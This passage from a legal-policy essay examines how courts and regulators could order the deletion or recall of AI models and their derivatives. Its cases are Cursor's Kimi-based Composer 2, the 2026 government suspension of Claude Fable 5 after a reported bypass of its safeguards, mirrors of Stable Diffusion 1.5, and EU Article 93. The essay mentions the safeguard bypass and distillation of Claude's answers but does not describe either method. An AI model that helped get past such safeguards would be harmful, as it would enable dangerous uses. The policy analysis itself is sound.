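The model name that Fynn found also contained "0317". If that means March 17, Cursor was still working on the model three weeks after Anthropic's accusation, though it may have chosen K2.5 much earlier. Cursor would be too late if protection ended with the first public accusation, but not if it ended with a court ruling, because no court has ruled.

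**Knowledge.** Anthropic's post named Moonshot but not Kimi K2.5, so it gave Cursor a reason to ask questions but little to check. Cursor's silence about using Kimi looks bad, though VentureBeat suggests commercial reasons for it: Cursor wanted investors to see it as a research company, and some customers are wary of Chinese models. Hiding the base model doesn't show that Cursor knew how Moonshot had trained it, but it does make it harder for customers to investigate, and a court could reasonably count that against a builder that asks for leniency.

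**Ties.** Moonshot said that Cursor used Kimi through an authorized commercial arrangement with Fireworks AI, a company that hosts models. This is an ordinary business relationship, and nothing in these accounts suggests that Moonshot controls Cursor or that Cursor was helping Moonshot evade anything.

**Contribution.** Cursor said about a quarter of the computing behind Composer 2 went into the Kimi base and the rest into its own training, as eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* reports. If Claude's answers accounted for a tenth of K2.5's value, and computing were a fair measure of value, they would account for a quarter of that, or a fortieth, of Composer 2's value. But computing may be a poor measure. Anthropic said the requests targeted coding, and Cursor sells coding tools, so the answers could have contributed much more to Composer 2 than to Kimi as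 a whole.

Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) suggests a better way to find out, which is to estimate how well the model would have worked on the second-best base. Cursor could make that estimate because it compared possible base models on its own tests before choosing K2.5, and tried the first stage of its training method on a smaller Qwen model. Under the "in part" wording, the estimate wouldn't matter, since even a tiny contribution would be enough.

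On these facts, Cursor looks much more like A than like the affiliate. To cover Composer 2 in its order, a court should require the claimant to name Cursor and prove the middle link against it. Anthropic complained that Moonshot broke Anthropic's terms of service and its restrictions on access from China. Moonshot's breach of those terms would not by itself give Anthropic a claim against Cursor.

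### A graded order

For the running example, an order might read as follows.

1. The developer must stop supplying the named model. The developer and its affiliates must delete every copy and derivative they control, however little of it comes from the unlawful data.
2. For two years, the developer and its affiliates must keep complete training records for any new model that does the same work as the banned one. If they cannot produce the records, the court will presume that the new model is a derivative.
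3. Within 14 days, the developer must give the court a list of its customers and licensees, write to each of them, and post this order wherever it offered the model. Recipients that supplied the model to others must pass the notice on if they want protection under paragraph 4.
4. A holder may apply for protection within 90 days. It must show that it started before it had notice of the wrong, made reasonable inquiries, and does not act for the developer. While the court considers the application, the claimant may not seek deletion of the holder's model.
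5. A protected holder may continue its existing product on terms set by the court. It may not give the weights to anyone else.
6. A holder that has retrained or replaced its model may ask the court's expert to confirm that the new version falls outside this order.
7. Protection under paragraph 4 does not cover a copy that independent testing shows to be dangerous. The holder must secure such a copy immediately, and the court will decide within seven days whether the holder must delete it.

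Paragraphs 1 and 2 deal with the affiliate, which should be a named defendant if the claimant knows about it. Paragraph 4 lets A and B apply for protection, and by applying they accept the court's authority over their copies. Relying on applications is a weakness of paragraph 7, because a company that suspects its copy is dangerous may decide not to apply. If the developer hosts the model, the order would also need to let it keep the servers running for protected customers only.

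C started too late to qualify for protection, but the claimant would still have to sue it separately. C would then find it hard to argue that its losses should count for much.

### Comparing harm with loss

The reason for treating these companies differently is easiest to see with numbers. For each holder, the court should compare:

chance of evasion or harm × harm averted, against the loss from deletion

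Suppose that any copy that helped the developer evade the order, or exposed the people in its data, would cause $5 million of harm. The probabilities below cover the next three years. The probabilities and losses are invented, though A's loss is the $390,000 from the earlier example of an immediate order.

| Holder | Chance of evasion or harm | Expected harm averted | Loss from immediate deletion | Result |
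| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Affiliate | 90% | $4,500,000 | $1,000,000 | Delete now |
| Firm A | 2% | $100,000 | $390,000 | Continue on conditions |
| Firm B | 1% | $50,000 | $80,000 | Continue on conditions |
| Firm C | 10% | $500,000 | $100,000 | Delete, after a hearing |

B's figure applies only if its student model came from the developer's model. If the evidence supported only a 50% chance of that, the expected benefit of deletion would fall to $25,000.

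A court also has choices between immediate deletion and letting A continue indefinitely. A four-month phase-out would cost A $150,000, which is still more than the $100,000 of expected harm. At a 2 percent risk, then, A should pay a royalty and keep its software. If the risk were higher, the answer would change. Suppose that A would otherwise use the software for 36 months, and that the harm is equally likely in any month. A phase-out prevents the harm in the last 32 months, so it is worthwhile when:

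p × $5 million × 32/36 > $150,000

That is true when p, the three-year risk, is above about 3.4 percent. Immediate deletion would also prevent the harm in the first four months, but it would cost A another $240,000. It is worth that extra cost when:

p × $5 million × 4/36 > $240,000

Here, a phase-out is the best choice for A unless the risk, p, is above about 43 percent. The court does not need a precise estimate, because the choice is the same whether the risk is 5 percent or 40 percent.

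For a dangerous model, the thresholds are much lower. If an attack would do $1 billion of harm, the same calculation favors immediate deletion once the three-year risk exceeds about 0.2 percent. To help keep the risk below that level, paragraph 5 bars A from sharing the weights. If A had already given copies to its clinics, the court would have to consider every clinic's security as well.

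## Whether a court could recall a dangerous model family

Even a well-written order affects only the copies somebody can find and the people a court can command. A few missed copies may not matter much if the complaint is about unlawful data, but if the model can guide someone through making a poison gas, one may be enough to cause the harm the order was meant to prevent.

A recall would begin with the developer's servers and work outward, and the court would generally have less power at each step.

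| Where the copies are | Whom a US court could order | Authority | What would escape |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The developer's servers | The developer | It is a party to the case | Stolen weights, and students that others have distilled |
| Clouds that offer the model under license | The developer and, once they have notice, probably the cloud companies | Rule 65(d)(2), if they supply the model together with the developer | The same |
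| Model-hosting websites | The developer, for its own page; the website, in some cases | Copyright and criminal law, but no general power over dangerous files | Copies on other websites or under other names |
| Known businesses, such as firm A | Each business that the claimant brings into the case | The business is then a party | Businesses that nobody has identified |
| Private copies | Nobody, until somebody identifies the holder | A legislature would have to ban possession to reach holders in general | Nearly all of them |
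| Derivative models | Their holders, given evidence of where the model came from | The same as for other copies | Students without training records |
| Copies abroad | Holders with staff or property in the United States | Otherwise a foreign court or regulator has to act | Holders in countries that do not cooperate |

### Claude Fable 5's 18 days offline

The first two steps can take only hours. In June 2026 the US government, without going to court, forced Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 three days after its release.

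According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Amazon called administration officials on the evening of June 11 and shared a report on how its researchers had got around the safeguards on Anthropic's model. At least five other companies also called that evening or the next morning. Officials then spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. on June 12 and gave the company 90 minutes to take it down.

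The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), and users had lost access by about 10 p.m. The order covered Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a version of the same model that had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected partners. Anthropic's other models stayed online.

The order barred only foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. With better records of nationality, Anthropic might have kept the models running for many American customers.

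The government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of US organizations on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services the next day, but the company still had to restore it on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the Commerce Department lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. Anthropic had also trained a new filter, which it said blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time but also blocked more harmless coding requests than before.

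Anthropic could bring the model back so quickly because it had switched the model off without destroying it. Being able to reverse a shutdown is useful when people disagree about the danger, as they did here. Katie Moussouris, who runs a security company and had seen Amazon's report, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it. A source familiar with the government's thinking replied that Anthropic had not taken the problem seriously and could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access. Just Security, a website on law and national security, points out that the government published neither the order nor its reasons, so the public can't easily judge who is right.

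#### Could a judge have done the same?

The Commerce Department most likely relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, according to Just Security. The act lets the department privately tell a company that it needs a license for certain activities. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) considered this authority plausible but the facts unclear. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog doubts that letting someone use a model counts as exporting it.

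A judge would need a different basis. Under Rule 65(b) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a judge can issue a temporary restraining order before hearing the other side if sworn facts show that waiting would cause immediate and irreparable injury. The order lasts up to 14 days and can be extended once for the same period, so an 18-day suspension would fit within that limit. But someone would first have to bring a valid legal claim and give the judge specific facts, whereas Anthropic said the government's letter contained no details of the security concern.

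The government's method would probably not have worked for an open-weight model. US export rules generally exempt software that anyone can already download. And the R Street Institute, a think tank that criticized the order, argues that export controls need physical chokepoints, where inspectors can track goods by serial number.

#### What customers did

Customers first had to find out whether they were using the model. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advised businesses to look for it inside sales software, coding tools and services from other vendors. Some products switch to the newest model automatically, so a company could have been using Fable 5 without choosing it. The firm also advised customers to check contracts, data rules and testing requirements before moving work to another model.

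Business Standard's *Fable 5 shutdown exposes geopolitics of AI access, risks of dependence* quotes the founder of an Indian security company, who complained that a technology people had paid for "was revoked inside ninety minutes". Ninety minutes was the deadline given in the phone call, but the formal order took effect over about four and a half hours. That was still far too short for a business like A, which would need four months to replace its model. However, few businesses could have come to depend on Fable 5, because it had been available for only three days.

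Some developers did turn to Chinese models that month. KrASIA's *Chinese AI usage by US firms soared after Mythos restrictions* used data from OpenRouter, a service that lets users switch among more than 400 models. In the last week of June, Chinese models handled 25 trillion tokens there, more than twice as many as at the end of May and 78 percent more than US models.

The suspension was probably only part of the reason. The Chinese company Z.ai released a strong new model, GLM-5.2, in the same month. Chinese models were also much cheaper, and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase moved much of its work to them because of rising fees. The change had also started earlier. Gordon (2026), in *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI*, reports that Chinese companies already made the four most-used models on OpenRouter in the week of the suspension, which began on a Friday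 night.

Nobody appears to have published figures on how many Fable 5 customers left Anthropic, waited, or moved to one of its older models.

A shutdown also does not stop models distilled from the original. Kimi K3 is one of these if the White House official was right about how Moonshot made it.

### Stable Diffusion 1.5 and its copies

Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator released in 2022, is a better example of what happens when anyone can download a model's weights. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory announced in *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* that researchers had found hundreds of known images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, a public dataset used to train Stable Diffusion and other models.

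In the full report, *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (2023), Thiel recommended that developers deprecate such models and that distribution stop "where feasible" (quoted in PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM*, 2024). CSAM stands for child sexual abuse material.

The objection was to what the model could do as well as to its training data. A case study by the child-safety organization Thorn, published by Partnership on AI (2024), called Stable Diffusion 1.5 a "uniquely high risk". Besides the abuse images, the model had learned from sexually explicit pictures of adults and ordinary pictures of children. Removing only the illegal images from the dataset would have left that combination in place.

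Thiel told Fortune (2023) that legitimate platforms could stop offering downloads, particularly of versions that lacked safeguards and that people often used to make abusive images. He named CivitAI, a website popular with people who make AI-generated pornography, as a platform with too few protections. He did not claim that anyone could destroy every copy.

The main download page stayed up for another eight months, until Runway, a New York company that had helped develop the model, removed it from Hugging Face at the end of August 2024. Runway called this a "planned deprecation" of models it no longer maintained, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. The removal came after Thiel's recommendation, but Runway did not give that as its reason, and no court had ordered it. Runway took down only its own page and had no control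 over what other users had uploaded.

Copies were still easy to find two years later. In July 2026, an archive on Hugging Face linked to a file identical to Runway's original and to a compressed version. Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card* from August 2026 is the page for another mirror. It includes a notice that the original is deprecated and instructions for using the copy.

A website could look for copies of a banned file by comparing hashes, which are short fingerprints of a file's contents. Runway's original and the exact copy have the same hash, so a search would find that copy even under a new name. The compressed version has a different hash, so the website would miss it unless it compared the weights themselves.

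Derivatives also remained online. In August 2026, an adapter on Hugging Face still listed Runway's deleted page as its base model. Its maker had trained it on images generated by early versions of Stable Diffusion. Anyone who wants to run the adapter can get the base model's weights from a mirror.

Commercial services can withdraw a model more simply, by redirecting requests to another one. DeepInfra tells developers on its *stable-diffusion-v1-5* page that it replaced the model because few people used it and now sends requests to a newer image generator. Customers' software keeps working, though their pictures may look different. Automatic substitution would be much riskier for A, whose clinics need somebody to test a new model before relying on it.

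#### Can a court order the website to remove other people's copies?

A court's power to recall a model family depends on why the models are unlawful. If the weights contain an infringing copy of someone's work, section 512(j) of the Copyright Act allows a court to order a hosting website to block access to specific material. No similar federal law covers a file that is merely dangerous.

In *Hassell v. Bird* (2018), a lawyer won a defamation judgment against a former client over reviews on Yelp. The trial court ordered Yelp to remove them, although the lawyer had not sued Yelp. The Supreme Court of California overturned that part of the order. Most of the justices who voted to do so relied on section 230 of the Communications Act, which protects websites from being treated as the publisher of other people's posts. No court seems to have decided whether section 230 protects a website that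 hosts model weights.

Section 230 does not block federal criminal prosecutions, and the threat of one might persuade a website to act without a civil order. *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* (2026) argues that developers, researchers and company representatives who provide a generative model can face legal risk when users make child abuse images with it.

#### Does removal reduce use?

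Wilf-Townsend doubts that a deletion order would help much once copies are widespread, and thinks individual lawsuits may be unable to address the harms of open-weight models.

Thiel's argument for removal holds even if some copies survive. Many people use whatever is easiest to find, and some will give up if they have to search for a working copy, check that it is genuine and run it on their own computer. Osborne and colleagues found that downloads on Hugging Face are highly concentrated, so removing a small number of pages could block most of the easy access, at least until people find the mirrors.

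Stable Diffusion 1.5 does not give a clear test of this. The archive mentioned above had only three downloads in the month before July 2026, but other mirrors may have had many more. Its maker also described the model as several generations out of date, so people would have had good reason to stop using it even if Runway had done nothing. To measure the effect of removal, somebody would have to compare downloads from all the mirrors before and after August 2024 with downloads of a similar model that stayed up.

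### Private copies and holders abroad

Beyond the large websites, a recall depends on identifying who has copies. Once the claimant knows that A has one, it can bring A into the case, and the court can then secure the weights and decide what A must do, as in the graded order. The court can also make the developer and hosting websites disclose who downloaded the model. But a download log may contain little more than a temporary internet address, and it will not include anyone who received the file from a friend or on a hard drive.

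The claimant could sue unknown holders under a placeholder name such as "John Doe" while trying to identify them. That works for a few suspects, but doing it for thousands would take years, and each could copy the weights again in the meantime.

A US court can order an American company to delete weights from its servers in another country, but it can't send officers there to check. If someone abroad with no connection to the United States holds a copy, the claimant usually has to go to a local court, which may not recognize the American order.

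A court's order may be unenforceable abroad even when it targets a website instead of the person causing the harm. In *Google v. Equustek* (2017), the company Datalink kept selling products online in breach of Canadian court orders. Google, which had done nothing wrong, removed 345 of Datalink's web pages from its Canadian search results, but Datalink moved its sales to new pages. The Supreme Court of Canada then upheld an order requiring Google to remove Datalink's websites from its results worldwide. Later that year, a federal court in California blocked enforcement of the order in the United States because of section 230.

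A person sharing banned weights could change pages just as easily. The Canadian order covered whole websites, so the claimant did not have to come back for each new page, but it applied only to Google.

### The European Commission's recall power

Article 93 of the EU's AI Act expressly allows the European Commission to request that the provider of a general-purpose model restrict its supply, withdraw it or recall it. American law gives regulators no such express power. The provider is normally the company that developed the model and put it on the European market, wherever it is based. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce such requests with fines of up to 3 percent of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

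The Commission may first hold a structured dialogue with the provider and can make any commitments the provider offers legally binding. Anthropic and the US government reached a broadly similar result over Fable 5, but they negotiated after the model was offline.

No recall under Article 93 appears to be public so far, and it is unclear what recalling an open-weight model would involve. The act defines the recall of an AI *system* as getting it returned, taking it out of service or disabling its use, but it doesn't separately define the recall of a *model*. A provider can't disable weights on somebody else's computer. Realistically, the Commission could at most require the provider to stop distributing the weights, warn the people it knows about and ask websites to remove copies.

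Article 93 does not cover A unless A becomes a provider. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a builder who modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of the modified version if the modification uses more than a third as much computing as the original training. If the builder can't find out how much computing the original training used, the threshold is a third of a fixed amount instead. For the most powerful models, which the act treats as posing a systemic risk, the fixed amount is 10²⁵ operations.

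A would have to do an extraordinary amount of fine-tuning to reach that level. Suppose it uses one processor that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second:

10¹⁵ × 86,400 seconds ≈ 8.6 × 10¹⁹ operations a day

A third of 10²⁵ is about 3.3 × 10²⁴, so the processor would have to run for more than a century to reach it. Almost every business that fine-tunes a large model will therefore fall outside Article 93. National authorities have separate powers over AI systems that present a risk, and those powers may cover a finished product like A's software.

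Cursor is an exception. It says it used about three times as much computing to train Composer 2 as the Kimi base had taken, which is about nine times the threshold. If Composer 2 counts as a general-purpose model and Cursor offers it in Europe, the Commission could send a request to Cursor directly.

The threshold measures the effort that goes into changing a model rather than how dangerous the result is. A malicious builder could remove a model's safeguards with a few hours of cheap fine-tuning and stay far below the threshold, while a careful company that spent heavily on making the model safer might exceed it.

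### What 100 remaining copies can do

Suppose there are 10,000 copies of a dangerous model, and a recall removes 99 percent of them:

10,000 × (1 − 0.99) = 100 copies left

A recall that left only a hundredth of a model's users would be a great success if harm grows with the number of users. Each person who uses an image generator to make abusive pictures adds to the harm, so if a hundredth of them remain and behave as before, about a hundredth of the harm remains. The result would be similar for a model used to write fraudulent emails.

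It may be a failure if one holder is enough to cause a disaster. Let p be the chance that any one holder uses the model for an attack, and n the number of holders. If the holders act independently, the chance of at least one attack is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Chance that a given holder attacks | Chance of an attack with 10,000 copies | Chance of an attack with 100 copies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | Almost 100% | 63% |
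| 1 in 10,000 | 63% | 1% |
| 1 in 1 million | 1% | 0.01% |

A recall that leaves 100 copies can still prevent most of the danger if attackers are rare, but it prevents much less if they are common.

This calculation is too optimistic because the people who comply are not a random selection of the holders. A clinic that receives a court order will probably delete its copy, but someone planning an attack will not. If the only attacker among the 10,000 holders keeps his copy, the recall will have removed 99 percent of the copies without reducing the danger from existing holders.

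A recall would still make it harder for future attackers to get the model. Someone who decided a year later to make a poison gas would have to find one of the remaining copies instead of downloading the model from a well-known website. He might give up, waste time on a fake, or ask for help from someone who reports him.

The remaining copies can also multiply. If their number doubled every month, 100 copies would become more than 10,000 in seven months. A court that wants to limit the number has to keep checking websites after the first round of removals, and somebody has to pay for that work.

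### How soon another model could replace it

A recall also does little good if people can download another model with the same dangerous ability. Gordon reports that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, estimated that its models were three to six months behind the world's best. That is the company's own estimate of general performance, so it may not apply to a specific skill such as planning a chemical attack.

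Suppose that it does, and that a court recalls an open-weight model that is as good as any in the world. An equally capable model from another company will be available in three to six months. If the danger would otherwise be spread evenly over three years, the recall prevents only this share of it:

3/36 to 6/36, or about 8 to 17 percent

A phase-out is worth less if attackers will soon have another model that is just as dangerous. In the earlier example, four months' notice saved A $240,000 and left A's copy running for only a small part of the three years. But if another model will match the dangerous one in three months, A will give up its copy only after attackers have an alternative. The phase-out then prevents almost nothing and still costs A $150,000. A court would do better to make A secure its weights at once and then consider whether A needs to replace the model at all.

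A recall harms A less if A can easily switch to another model. But if that model has the same dangerous ability, the court has made A switch for little benefit.

Anthropic said other models could already do what had alarmed the government about Fable 5. It tested eight, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, and found that all of them could produce the one demonstration of an attack in Amazon's report. But an administration official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the level set by Mythos.

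Other models may match the one result in Amazon's report and still be far behind Mythos 5 in finding and exploiting software flaws generally. Anthropic itself says Mythos 5 is better at this than any other model. So before ordering a recall, a court should have an independent tester check whether the best models that would remain available can do the specific dangerous task. Comparing general benchmark scores could make the gap on that task look larger or smaller than it is.

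The problem with letting a developer defend its model by pointing to others is that if five companies release equally dangerous models, each can say that recalling only its own would achieve nothing. A court normally decides one case at a time and can't order all five recalled unless somebody sues all five. A regulator can set a rule for the whole industry, although an American or European rule would not bind a developer that operates entirely elsewhere.

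A recall can also send users to models that are harder to recall. "Restricting an American model can immediately create an opening for a Chinese competitor," Anastasios Angelopoulos of Arena, a company that compares AI models, told Fortune (2026). Many Chinese competitors publish their models' weights. A customer that leaves a hosted model because a government might switch it off may choose a model with published weights, which nobody can shut down, and a later court would then have less control.

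This is a reason to require good evidence before recalling hosted models, but it doesn't rule out recalls. Customers would have less to fear from a process with published criteria and a quick hearing than from a phone call with a 90-minute deadline.

### What has to exist before release

Most of what a recall needs must be in place before the developer releases the model. Once people have downloaded the weights, nobody can find out who they were.

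A provider of a hosted model should keep a record of which businesses use it, what they use it for, and whom to call in an emergency. A court could then cut off risky uses while letting users such as clinics keep access. The provider should also name a substitute model that customers can test before they need it. A developer that releases open weights can require people to register before downloading them, but registration covers only the first recipient. Meta gave the original LLaMA model only to approved researchers in February 2023, and somebody posted the weights publicly within about a week. Registration also requires personal information that some legitimate researchers would rather not give.

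Every published derivative should carry a lineage record that names its base model, gives the hash of the exact file its maker used, and identifies any teacher model whose answers it was trained on. Hugging Face pages often list the base model, which is how the adapter for Stable Diffusion 1.5 can be traced to Runway's deleted page. Because dishonest builders can omit or falsify this information, the records are more useful to honest builders, who could quickly show that their model is unrelated to a dangerous one or has switched to a safe base.

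Under staged access, a developer can offer a new model through its own servers before publishing the weights, so that a recall is still possible if someone finds a serious danger in the first months. Anthropic gave the less restricted Mythos 5 only to selected partners, and the US government asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). A trial period on a server will not reveal abilities that appear only after someone changes the weights, so independent testers would need to fine-tune the model in a secure setting during that period. Staged access also delays builders like A, which need the weights to make their own products, and it does not help if an equally dangerous open-weight model is already available.

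A developer could set aside money before release, or buy insurance, to pay the switching costs of innocent builders. At $150,000 each, paying 500 businesses like A would cost $75 million, nearly as much as the estimated cost of training GPT-4. Requiring this for every open-weight release would stop universities and small companies from publishing harmless models, so the requirement should apply only to models with abilities that could plausibly lead to a recall. The fund could withhold payment until a builder had registered its copy and proved that it had deleted it. Like the payments to poultry farmers, this would give businesses a reason to come forward. An attacker would still have no reason to do so, because he has no use for a replacement that lacks the dangerous ability.
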